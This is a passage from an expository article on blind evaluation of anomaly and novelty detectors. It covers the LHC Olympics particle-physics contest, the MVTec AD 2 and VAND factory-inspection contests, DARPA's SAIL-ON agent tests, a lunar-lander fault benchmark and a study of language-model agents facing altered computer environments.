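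Organisers can reduce such failures by supplying a few practice inputs in the same format as the test. SAFE's organisers also used a language model to explain errors in the submission logs, and gave teams a separate score for each public video source, identified only by an anonymous label. A team could then see that its detector failed on one source without learning what the source was. Per-source scores also give participants more information to tune with, so organisers should provide them only for data that will not count towards the final result.

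A more basic objection is that organisers still have to guess which anomalies will occur in use. Keeping the anomalies hidden stops developers from tuning to them but doesn't make them more realistic. Developers may also guess the organisers' choices correctly, because both groups read the same papers. These problems limit what any blind score can establish. But an open test also relies on guessed anomalies, and it lets developers tune to them. Organisers can make their choices harder to predict by recruiting people from outside the field to propose anomalies and by changing the types each time.

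As with ImageNet-OOD, a pretrained model may have trained on the test pictures years earlier, even if the organisers now keep them on a locked server. SAFE carried this risk because it allowed teams to submit any model weights, and many of its real videos came from social media and other online sources.

New anomalies avoid most of this problem. Organisers can photograph new objects or make new recordings after the models' training data were collected, and keep them off the internet until the test is over. If only older material is available, organisers have to rely on what teams disclose. Cioppa and colleagues found no fully satisfactory way to control the use of outside data, beyond asking participants whether they had used any.

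## What blind contests have found

The LHC Olympics 2020 was the particle physics contest mentioned above, whose organisers withheld the type of anomaly in its three "black boxes". They later published the contents of the boxes alongside the teams' answers. Factory inspection contests drew more entries and gave each an exact score.

### The LHC Olympics

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together and records the particles that come out. Physicists have an accurate theory of the known particles and want to find any it leaves out. A new heavy particle would break up almost at once, often into quarks, and each quark would produce a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists can use the energies and directions of two jets to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. Ordinary collisions give a smooth spread of masses, with fewer collisions at higher values,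 while collisions that produced a new particle would give masses close to that particle's own. These masses are measured in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A proton has a mass of roughly 1 GeV, and 1,000 GeV make a teraelectronvolt (TeV).

A single collision is therefore almost no evidence of a new particle. CERN's *Machine learning ushers in a new paradigm for particle searches* explains this with an analogy. A flying elephant is an anomaly by itself, but to notice that a watering hole has more elephants than usual, you have to know how many usually come. Most of the detectors described so far look for single inputs that are anomalous by themselves, while the LHC Olympics tested whether teams could notice an excess of collisions that each look ordinary.

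Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021) used simulated collisions for the contest described in *The LHC Olympics 2020*. Teams practised on a development dataset of a million ordinary collisions and 100,000 labelled "signal" collisions. Each signal collision produced a new particle of 3.5 TeV, which broke up into two lighter particles of 500 and 100 GeV.

| Box | Signal | Ordinary collisions |
|---|---|---|
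| 1 | 834 collisions with a 3,823 GeV particle, which breaks up into particles of 732 and 378 GeV | Same simulator as the development data, with other settings |
| 2 | None | A different simulator |
| 3 | 3,200 collisions with a 4,200 GeV particle, which decays in two ways | Same simulator as the development data, with other settings again |

The organisers changed the simulation because real collisions never exactly match the simulations that physicists practise on. Box 1 held a million collisions, and its 834 signal collisions were too few to make a significant bump in a plot of the masses. In Box 3, the new particle decayed directly into two jets 1,200 times, and 2,000 times into one jet and a lighter particle, which then produced two more jets. The organisers chose these numbers so that finding only one kind of decay would not give a team strong evidence of a particle.

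### What the teams found in Box 1

Nine entries gave an answer for Box 1 before the organisers revealed the truth in January 2020. Three were within 200 GeV of the true mass, and a fourth was further off but had a stated uncertainty that covered it. Some of this could be luck. A random guess between 2,250 and 4,750 GeV would land within 200 GeV of the true mass 16% of the time, so nine guesses would give one or two hits on average. A team that copied the practice particle's mass of 3,500 GeV would have been off by more than 200 GeV.

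Only one entry, which used a four-step method, also got the other quantities right. Stein, Seljak and Dai (2020) published it unchanged in *Unsupervised in-distribution anomaly detection of new physics through conditional density estimation*.

1. Describe each collision by the mass M calculated from its two main jets and by four properties of those jets, such as whether a jet has two cores.
2. Estimate how common those jet properties are among collisions of mass M.
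3. Estimate how common they would be without a new particle, by interpolating from collisions with slightly lower and slightly higher masses.
4. Divide the first estimate by the second to get the anomaly score α.

If 10 in every 10,000 collisions at neighbouring masses have a certain kind of jet pair, and 25 in 10,000 do at mass M, then α is 2.5. Without a new particle, α should be close to 1 everywhere.

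This gets round the problem of the missing half of the ratio, described earlier, where a density model of normal data cannot supply the density of the anomalies. If a share λ of the collisions are signal, with density p_s, and the rest are background, with density p_b, then

α = (1 − λ) + λ · p_s / p_b.

So α rises with the ratio p_s / p_b, although the detector is given no description of the signal. The method works only if there are many anomalies of the same kind and they cluster in mass, so it could not recognise a single aeroplane among photographs of cats.

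The table compares the team's blind estimates with the truth.

| Quantity | Estimate | Truth | Error, in multiples of the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the new particle (GeV) | 3,772.9 ± 8.3 | 3,823 | 6.0 |
| Mass of the heavier product (GeV) | 727.8 ± 3.8 | 732 | 1.1 |
| Mass of the lighter product (GeV) | 374.8 ± 3.5 | 378 | 0.9 |
| Number of signal collisions | 1,000 ± 200 | 834 | 0.8 |

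Finding 834 collisions in a million and describing them this well is impressive. The estimate of the main mass was only 1.3% too low, but that error is six times the stated uncertainty, which probably covered random scatter but not errors in the method. Only a blind test with a known answer could have shown that the stated uncertainty was too small.

CERN's account also highlights Oz Amram and Christina Suarez of Johns Hopkins University, who came close to the right mass and production rate.

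Another of the four hits looks weaker on inspection. Zhongtian Dong trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled practice signal until it recognised 95% of the signal collisions held back for testing. On Box 1, the classifier had low confidence and flagged too many collisions, and Dong concluded that it might not have found any of the real signal. The mass it gave was still close, so a contest that scored only the mass would have counted this as a success.

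One team searched by hand and reported a real bump in the data. It came from a simulator setting that the organisers had changed, not from the new particle, so the answer key did not count it. Any test with simulated data runs the risk of leaving a real anomaly out of its answer key.

### The empty box and the particle nobody found

The organisers revealed Boxes 2 and 3 in the summer of 2020. Kasieczka and colleagues list these blind answers.

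| Method | Box 2 (truth: nothing) | Box 3 (truth: 4.2 TeV) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, a simple statistical test for outliers | 4.8 TeV | A particle that decays partly into invisible ones |
| VRNN, a recurrent neural network | 4.2 TeV | Nothing |
| UCluster, which groups similar collisions | 4.6 TeV | 3.1 TeV |
| QUAK, trained on sample signals | 5 TeV | 5 to 5.5 TeV |
| LDA, a method first used to find topics in text | Nothing | 5.4 to 6.4 TeV |

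Four of the five methods falsely reported a particle in the empty box, and none found the particle in Box 3. The VRNN team reported a 4.2 TeV particle in the empty box but found nothing in Box 3, which contained a particle of that mass.

The empty box is valuable because it can catch a team that would announce a discovery whatever the data. Searching in many places makes such false alarms likely. Suppose a team checks 50 separate ranges of mass and announces a particle if any range has an excess that chance would produce only 1% of the time. In an empty box, the probability of at least one such excess is

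1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Stein and colleagues also risked it, since they tried several combinations of jets and properties on Box 1 and kept the one with the most significant anomaly. Their answer was correct, but they submitted results only for that box, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

Kasieczka and colleagues link the false alarms to the sparse tail of the data, at high masses. A team that expects one collision will see three or more about 8% of the time by chance, whereas a team that expects 100 will practically never see 300. The change of simulator is another possible cause, because a detector that had learned the old background could have flagged the new one. A single empty box is not enough to separate the two explanations or to estimate how often a method raises false alarms. An organiser could easily do both by simulating, say, 20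 empty boxes with the familiar settings and 20 with new ones.

Box 3 had almost four times as many signal collisions as Box 1, so a shortage of anomalies does not fully explain the misses. The organisers point out that Box 1's signal had the same structure as the practice signal, while Box 3's did not, and that teams had to combine both kinds of decay in Box 3 to have strong evidence. Box 3's jets also had less of the internal structure that many methods relied on. But its signal still had a clear peak in mass, the feature most teams were looking for.

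QUAK shows that a method can do well on development data and still fail on hidden data. Its developers train one model on ordinary collisions and others on rough guesses at a signal, then look for collisions that fit a guess better than they fit the background. On the development data, a guess with the wrong structure still improved detection of a different signal. In places QUAK matched a classifier trained on the correct answer, but on the hidden boxes it was wrong both times.

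Even the successful teams relied on physical theory to reduce each collision to a few properties. No method found an anomaly by working directly from the full list of particles, which had up to 700 entries per collision.

### From simulated to real collisions

The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge, whose organisers reported their results in 2021, used more than a billion simulated collisions. Teams gave each collision an anomaly score, and the organisers tested the methods on known signals, then on a secret dataset whose signals the developers did not know. This made the task closer to ordinary out-of-distribution detection than the LHC Olympics' search for a cluster was.

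The LHC's experiments have since begun to use such methods on real data. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reviews these searches and reports that none has found new physics. Physicists cannot tell from this whether the methods missed something, because no one knows whether the real data contain new physics. The review also cites a mathematical proof that no statistical test can be sensitive to every possible departure from the background. It recommends running several methods with different assumptions, and says physicists have not yet agreed on how to validate them.

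Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events*, fitted a density model to 61 properties of each collision in public data from CMS, one of the LHC's large detectors. The collisions with the lowest density had jets with unusual internal structure, but their masses were spread out, whereas a new particle would make them cluster around one value. The researchers claim no discovery. Some collisions must always have the lowest density, so the existence of unusual ones is not evidence of new physics. When retrained, the model selected much the same collisions, which shows that the method is stable but not that it would find a new particle.

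### Factory inspection with MVTec AD 2

A factory can photograph plenty of good products but cannot list every way a product might go wrong, so developers of inspection systems usually train them on good products only. For years they compared their detectors on two similar photograph collections with public labels, VisA and MVTec AD, which the German software company MVTec released in 2019. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) observe in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that by 2025 the best models often differed by less than a percentage point on these tests. That is too little to rank them reliably, since retraining the same model can also change its score.

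Their replacement, MVTec AD 2, has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some are transparent or shiny, some lie in overlapping heaps, and some of the defects are tiny. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested INP-Former, which tries to reconstruct each image from a few typical patterns in that image and flags the parts it cannot reconstruct. Its AUROC for telling defective products from good ones was 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.989 on VisA, but only 0.634 on the public part of MVTec AD 2. The labels were public in all three tests, so secrecy did not cause the drop.

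The dataset has three test sets.

| Test set | Lighting | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Regular and changed | Public | Public |
| Private | Same as in training | Public | Hidden |
| Private mixed | The private scenes, under a random choice of seen and unseen lighting | Public | Hidden |

MVTec runs a server that scores the private sets. Developers are meant to use the public set for trying things out.

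Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, say that hidden labels reflect real inspection, where nobody knows which defects to expect. The test is less blind than this suggests, because developers can download and look at the private images, the public set has labelled examples of defects, and developers know that the lighting will change. In the terms used earlier, this is a test with labels withheld, and most of its anomalies are known unknowns.

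### The VAND contests of 2025 and 2026

The Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) workshop used MVTec AD 2 for its 2025 contest. Entries had to mark the defective pixels in each image, and the organisers scored them by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a scratch covers 1,000 pixels and a detector marks 800 pixels, 600 of them on the scratch. Precision is 600/800 = 75%, recall is 600/1,000 = 60%, and F1 is about 67%. The final ranking averaged each entry's ranks on the private set and the private mixed set.

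The table lists the five valid entries from 2025, three of the seven older detectors that the organisers used as baselines, and one entry from 2026.

| Detector | F1, private | F1, private mixed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (1st in 2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4.4% |
| RoBiS (2nd) | 51.0% | 46.5% | 8.8% |
| ASEG (3rd) | 50.4% | 44.5% | 11.8% |
| SuperAD (4th) | 47.8% | 43.2% | 9.5% |
| Filter-Former (5th) | 44.4% | 39.7% | 10.7% |
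| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8% | 9.0% | 58.7% |
| RD (baseline) | 18.1% | 16.7% | 7.7% |
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5.3% |

All five entries scored more than twice as high as the best baseline. Four of them built on INP-Former, and several teams altered their training images to imitate changes in lighting. The entries ranked in the same order on both private sets. The seven baselines had no such preparation, and their order changed under new lighting, with MSFlow falling from first to fourth.

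Part of the improvement over the baselines probably comes from choosing better thresholds. F1 depends on the threshold a detector uses to separate normal from defective pixels. AU-PRO measures how much of each defect a detector covers, averaged over thresholds that wrongly flag no more than a set share of normal pixels, here 5%. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an AU-PRO of 60.5% for its own entry on the private set and quotes 53.8% for PatchCore. The same two detectors scored 47.8% and 3.7% on F1. PatchCore's anomaly scores were therefore not much worse at locating defects, but its threshold brought its F1 close to zero.

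The 2025 contest had another track, on logical anomalies such as a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label. Its ground-truth labels were public, and the score used the best possible threshold for the test data. The winner's F1 of 93.6% was far higher than the results above, but a random detector got 77.3%. Defective images were so common that flagging every image would have given a high F1.

The *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (VAND, 2026) kept MVTec AD 2, added a track on defects in retail logistics, and offered prizes for efficiency. Some 2025 teams had used a different model for each product, but the 2026 inspection track required one design with the same settings for all eight products. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, report the scores in the last row of the table, which are 3.6 points above the 2025 winner on the private set and 2.9 points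 above it under mixed lighting. They do not say where their entry placed in 2026. Their method compares small patches of each image with stored patches from good products, using features from the pretrained network DINOv3, and sets its threshold from good products alone.

Even this detector is unreliable. Its F1 score on the private set was 88.5% for fabric, 26.4% for wall plugs and 11.6% for cans, so an average over the eight products would be a poor guide to its performance on cans. It also often failed to detect thin scratches and missing parts.

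### Did hiding the answers change the results?

The two contests withheld different things.

| | LHC Olympics | VAND 2025, inspection track |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Available to teams | Available to teams |
| Examples of anomalies | One kind of particle | Labelled defects in the public set |
| Could a test set have no anomalies? | Yes | No |
| Scores during the contest | None | Two submissions a week per account |
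| Answers afterwards | Published | Still hidden |

Isolating the effect of blindness would require scoring the same methods on the same anomalies, with and without knowledge of the answers. Box 1 of the LHC Olympics comes closest to this. Five of the nine blind entries missed its particle. After the reveal, three of those methods gave new results at roughly the right mass: one below 4 TeV, one at 3.5 TeV and one compatible with 3.8 TeV. The new VRNN results also no longer included the false alarm on the empty box.

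The published results don't show whether the developers adjusted their methods until the right peak appeared or the methods had simply improved in the meantime. But nobody reported the particle in Box 3, even after the answer was known.

The LHC Olympics cannot show whether blind testing changed a ranking, because the organisers chose not to rank the teams and many teams entered only some of the boxes. MVTec AD 2 allows a few comparisons between results on open and hidden data. The table gives F1 scores for SuperAD and SuperADD, which share a basic design.

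| Product | SuperAD, public | SuperAD, private | SuperADD, public | SuperADD, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 28.2% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Wall plugs | 19.2% | 13.7% | 79.2% | 26.4% |
| Cans | 0.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Average of all eight products | 39.4% | 47.8% | 62.6% | 57.4% |

SuperADD is ahead on both sets, but its lead shrinks from 23 points on the public set to 10 on the private one. Someone with only the public labels would have picked the better detector but greatly overestimated the improvement. Tuning to the public set could explain the smaller lead, but so could a difference in the defects. SuperAD scored higher on the private set than on the public one, even though Zhang and colleagues had chosen its threshold using the public labels. Roming and colleagues attribute their detector's lower private score on wall plugs to subtler defects, which they could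 judge only because the private images are open to inspection.

Liang and Osorio Rivera provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only one setting, the number of prototypes in INP-Former. Hiding the labels did not change which setting did better. On MVTec AD 2, one prototype had a higher AU-PRO than six on the public set (32.1% against 26.7%) and on both sets with hidden labels, the private set (37.1% against 34.5%) and the private mixed set (34.0% against 28.5%). The result reversed on the older MVTec AD, where six prototypes did better than one.

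Rankings can also change when nothing is hidden. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD with the same products and defects but new backgrounds. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and some detectors changed rank.

On this evidence, new and realistic test data matter at least as much as secrecy. But the evidence is limited to two related detectors and two settings of a third.

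The private scores in the VAND contest may also be slightly too high. The organisers computed the final ranking on the same two private sets that the server had used to score entries throughout the contest, and a team could open several accounts. The leaderboard held 136 entries from 42 users. A separate final set, like the one in the HDR challenge, would have shown whether the leaders had adapted to the private sets.

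An AUROC of 0.997 on MVTec AD and an F1 of 57% on the private set differ in both data and measure, so the gap between them does not show the effect of blindness. The 2025 and 2026 results are not comparable either, because the contests had different rules and the newer entry used a newer pretrained network. An organiser could measure the effect of blindness directly by assigning teams at random to two groups, giving only one group labelled examples of the test defects, and scoring both on fresh images of those defects and of others that neither group had seen.

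## Testing whether an agent notices that its environment has changed

An agent, such as a program that plays a board game or steers a spacecraft, chooses actions and observes their results. In tests of agents, a novelty is a change to the environment or its rules that the agent did not train for. Every observation can look normal even when the rules linking actions to results have changed, so an agent may miss a novelty if it only judges observations one at a time.

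Suppose an engine on a simulated lunar lander sticks on. The craft's height, speed and tilt at any moment may all be values that came up in training. The odd thing is that the program switches the engine off and the craft keeps turning. A detector has to compare what happened with what should have happened after that action. If s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, the fault changes

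p(s′ | s, a),

the probability of each next state, even if s and s′ are both common by themselves.

The agent's behaviour also limits what it can notice. Suppose a new rule in Monopoly applies only to a player who owns every green property. An agent that never buys them all will never encounter the rule, so no analysis of its observations could reveal it. The agent can explore to look for changes, but each exploratory move may weaken its position in the game.

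### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out the problem in *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for proposals under a programme that ran until 2023. The call defines novelty as situations that violate explicit or implicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme's manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of chess rules that change mid-game, and asked whether an AI system would know that the board had become larger or that rooks could now move like bishops.

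DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their solutions on novelties they had invented themselves. It therefore paid some teams to create novelties and others to build agents. Anyone bidding for both jobs had to explain how they would prevent their novelties from giving their own agent an advantage. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, with a "firewall" between them.

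The teams also developed a hierarchy of novelties. Its final version has eight types in three categories.

| Category | Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
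| | Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| | Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| | Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military domain. The domains included Monopoly, the video games Angry Birds and Minecraft, and image recognition.

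According to Holder and colleagues, the programme's novelties were meant to be "truly unknown and unknowable" to an agent and its designer. But DARPA asked the agent teams in its call to help revise the hierarchy, so they knew which types of novelty to prepare for, though not the particular changes. Many of the novelties were therefore closer to known unknowns.

### A change in the middle of a Monopoly tournament

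Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe GNOME, a simulator for the programme's Monopoly tests. In Monopoly, up to four players roll two dice to move round a board, buy properties and charge each other rent. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses there, which raises the rent steeply. A player wins when all the others are bankrupt.

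GNOME can alter the game of Monopoly in hundreds of ways. If it recolours Boardwalk, one of the two dark blue properties, lime green, the owner can build there at once because Boardwalk is now the only property in its colour group. Turning both dark blue properties lime green introduces a new colour but doesn't change play.

Some changes are obvious, such as playing with five dice. A loaded die is harder to spot because each roll is still a number from one to six. Suppose it lands on six a third of the time. In six rolls it gives two sixes on average, where a fair die gives one, a difference far too small to be convincing. In 60 rolls it gives about 20 sixes, while a fair die gives about ten and would rarely give 20.

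The agent under test plays a tournament against three programs with fixed strategies. In a tournament of 40 games, for example, the first nine might follow the usual rules and the rest might follow changed rules. The developers don't know when the change will come, and the evaluators vary it slightly between tournaments. The agent has to signal when it is confident that the game has changed, and keep playing without stopping to retrain. The evaluators run several tournaments for each change because the results depend partly on dice rolls.

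Kejriwal and Thomas claim that novelties produced this way are free of "model-selection bias", which arises when developers write their own novelties and keep whichever version of an agent scores best on them. To avoid this bias, GNOME's developers published one novelty generator for practice and kept the one for the evaluations private. In a later Monopoly evaluation, reported in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), the evaluators also knew nothing about the agent's design, so they could not choose changes to suit or defeat it.

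Separating the teams removes the most direct form of the bias, but some bias can return through feedback. The evaluators periodically released a few of the novelties they had used, so that teams could improve before the next evaluation on the rest. Teams could then select agents that suited the evaluators' style of change. The evaluators also drew on a library of 45 to 50 novelties, although DARPA had asked for unpredictable generators rather than a large prepared list. An agent might also detect a change from a clue in the software, such as a new format in the game's records. GNOME relied on the teams' good faith not to exploit such clues.

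### Measuring delay, false alarms and misses

Ordinary accuracy can be very misleading in this kind of trial. Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, tested agents on Angry Birds, with 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 altered ones. In a trial with 15 normal levels, an agent that reports a change on every level would be right on 100 of the 115, an accuracy of 87%, without having noticed anything.

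The real results had the same problem. One agent scored 19% accuracy on a change that it never correctly detected. Another scored only 14% on a different change, although it detected that change in 54% of trials and never raised a false alarm.

The SAIL-ON measures instead treat each trial as a whole. A trial is correctly detected if the agent raises its first alarm after the change. It is a false alarm if the first alarm comes before the change, and a missed change if the agent never raises one. An episode is one game or level, and detection delay is the number of changed episodes that pass before the alarm. SAIL-ON averaged the delay over correctly detected trials only.

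In this made-up example, two agents play five tournaments of 20 games each.

| Tournament | First changed game | Quick agent's first alarm | Cautious agent's first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 16 |

The measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Quick agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | 60% | 80% |
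| False alarms before the change | 40% | 0% |
| Missed changes | 0% | 20% |
| Average detection delay | 1 game | 5 games |

The quick agent would suit an operator who can check an alarm easily and loses a lot with every game played under the wrong rules, while the cautious one would suit an operator who has to shut down a factory at each alarm.

The average delay leaves out the cautious agent's miss in tournament 4. If the miss counts as a delay of seven games, the number left in that tournament, the average rises to 5.4. Published averages differ in whether they include misses. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reports an average of 5.86 steps for a Monopoly agent that noticed changes either in a single step or not at all. That average is above one only because it includes the games in which the agent missed the change.

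Later task performance needs separate measures. SAIL-ON compared each agent with a baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty:

novelty reaction performance = agent's result after the change / baseline's result before it

performance task improvement = agent's result after / (agent's result after + baseline's result after).

Suppose the baseline wins 65% of games before the change and 40% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The first measure is 60/65 = 0.92, so the agent wins nearly as often as the baseline did before the change. The second is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6, and anything above 0.5 means that the agent does better than the baseline in the changed game. The second is fairer when a change makes the game harder for everyone. Pinto and colleagues use the name "novelty reaction performance" for a different formula, which would give 60/(65 + 60) = 0.48 here, so readers should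 check the definition before comparing papers.

### What the agents achieved

In an independent team's test, Peng and colleagues' agent detected 73.8% of the changes and raised no false alarms. The evaluators kept the missed changes secret so that nobody could tune the agent to them. The agent's win rate didn't always fall in games where it missed a change, which suggests that some changes didn't require a new strategy.

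*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) gives fuller results for an agent that did best on most measures in an early SAIL-ON evaluation. Each trial had 100 games. Class changes added new kinds of object or action, attribute changes altered values such as rents, and representation changes altered things such as the order of the properties.

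| Type of change | Difficulty | Trials correctly detected | Best competitor | Win rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71% |
| | Medium | 47% | 20% | 65% |
| | Hard | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| | Hard | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| Representation | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75% |
| | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78% |
| | Hard | 32% | 20% | 82% |

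The agent had won 76% of games before the changes. It detected hard class changes more often than hard representation changes, but won far fewer games after the class changes. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent noticed a change. The evaluators' difficulty labels also did not predict detection, since the agent detected hard class changes slightly more often than easy ones.

The 2023 evaluation, which used more than 60 hidden changes and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games, had much better results. The agent detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of change type and difficulty, and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms. The types of change differed from those in 2021, so the two sets of figures do not show how much agents had improved.

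The 2023 agent predicts the next state of the board from the rules and compares it with what happens. Suppose a player with $500 pays the usual $50 fine to leave jail. The agent predicts that $450 will remain. If $477 remains instead, it tries other fines and finds that only $23 fits. Monopoly's rules are exact, so a single mismatch shows that a rule has changed, which helps to explain why there were no false alarms. Detecting a change in the dice requires a statistical method, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent keeps a running estimate of how often each die shows each number.

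The misses in the ninth combination happened because the agent never took the action that would have revealed the change, as in the earlier example of the green properties.

Holder, Senator and colleagues summarise the programme's three major evaluations as lessons instead of overall scores. One lesson is that performing well after a change does not directly depend on detecting it. Some agents coped because their methods didn't rely on the details that had changed. Agents that could describe a novelty didn't adapt to it significantly better either.

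DARPA had wanted a theory of novelty with measures of how hard each kind is for AI systems, but Holder and colleagues report that there is still no clear way to predict this. They consider hiding the novelties essential, though they acknowledge that hiding them makes results hard for reviewers to verify.

### Faults in a simulated lunar lander

Small deviations from a prediction are normal in physical systems, so a detector cannot treat every mismatch as a change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) presents a public test for such detectors and demonstrates it on one task, LunarLander, in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The program had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). At each step it receives eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing.

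Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. Three of these score observations or short stretches of flight, using Mahalanobis distance, estimated density or the error in reconstructing the data. Another computes statistics such as averages and trends over recent steps, and a fifth adds up deviations over time. A sixth measures how fast similar flights move apart. The remaining two learn to predict the next state from the current state and the action. One of these, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), draws many predictions ŝ from several networks and uses the error of the closest:

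anomaly score = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖².

They then tested the detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 flights for each. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. For each anomaly, the table gives the best AUROC of any detector and that detector's average delay before raising an alarm.

| Anomaly | What happens | Best AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random errors enter all readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
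| Dropout | Some readings fall to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings move to the wrong times | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Old readings replace current ones | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | One engine command keeps repeating | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement becomes larger | 0.927 | 297.3 |
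| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | Movements slowly become larger | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Detectors did almost perfectly when the readings became strange. They did much worse when observations were delayed, because each delayed reading had been normal a moment earlier.

The result for action-conditioned dynamics is the lowest, which may partly be due to the labels. They mark every step after 166 as anomalous, including those on which the main engine is off and nothing is altered. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The altered movements also affect the rest of the flight, so 0.65 is not a strict limit.

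A detector with a high AUROC could still raise its alarm too late to be useful. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector raised no alarm before the flight ended. PEDM had the best AUROC on scaled dynamics but took nearly 300 steps on average, because its alarm threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data. The detector based on recent statistics had a slightly lower AUROC there, 0.899, but took only 27 steps.

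Detection also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the fault made each movement 15% larger and 0.927 when it made each movement 120% larger. A score for "scaled dynamics" is therefore hard to interpret without the scale.

Detecting the effects of a fault is also different from identifying the fault. The best detector for the stuck actuator measured only how common the states were. It detected that the craft had ended up in unusual positions, but it had no information about whether the engines were responding to commands.

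### Comparing scores from the same moment

Even when nothing is wrong, the craft starts a flight high and moving and may end it resting on the ground. A detector whose score rises over such a flight will appear to detect any anomaly that starts partway through.

Suppose a detector gives the six steps of a normal flight scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If a test labels the last three steps as anomalous, the detector's AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the flight was normal throughout. Mittag and colleagues instead compare an altered flight with a normal one that starts from the same conditions, using the same steps of each. If the altered flight also scores 4, 5 and 6 on its last three steps, the two sets of scores are identical and the AUROC is 0.5.

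This correction greatly changed some results. The detector that measures how fast flights move apart had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the test compared late steps with early ones. It still scored 0.812 on normal flights with a pretend anomaly at step 166. In the time-matched comparison it scored 0.539, close to guessing. PEDM fell only from 0.935 to 0.874 and had the highest average of the eight detectors.

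Time-matching does not correct the delay figures. Because every anomaly begins at step 166, a timer set to that step would have a delay of zero and no false alarms before the change. Varying the starting point, as GNOME does, would expose such a timer.

The code for all nine anomalies in OOD-RL-Bench is public, so developers can tune a detector to them. An organiser could run a blind test by adding private anomalies through the same software. The published scores also come from a single trained program on one task. In five of the nine cases, the researchers altered the recording after the flight, so the program never reacted to the anomaly. Only the other four, the stuck actuator and the three changes in dynamics, test how an agent's response to an anomaly affects the detector's input.

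### Agents built on language models

Recent tests apply the same idea to language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, start from a task a model has completed by typing commands. They find an assumption the solution relied on, such as having permission to write to a certain folder, and change the computer so that the assumption no longer holds. The instructions stay the same and the task is still possible, but the old solution fails.

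Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another, Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on the first set. However, Singh and colleagues kept only changes that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once, which probably favours it over the other models.

A failure could mean that the model didn't understand what had changed or that it couldn't find another way to do the task. To separate the two, the researchers also ran each task with the change stated in the instructions:

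recovered share = (success when told − success when not told) / (success before the change − success when not told).

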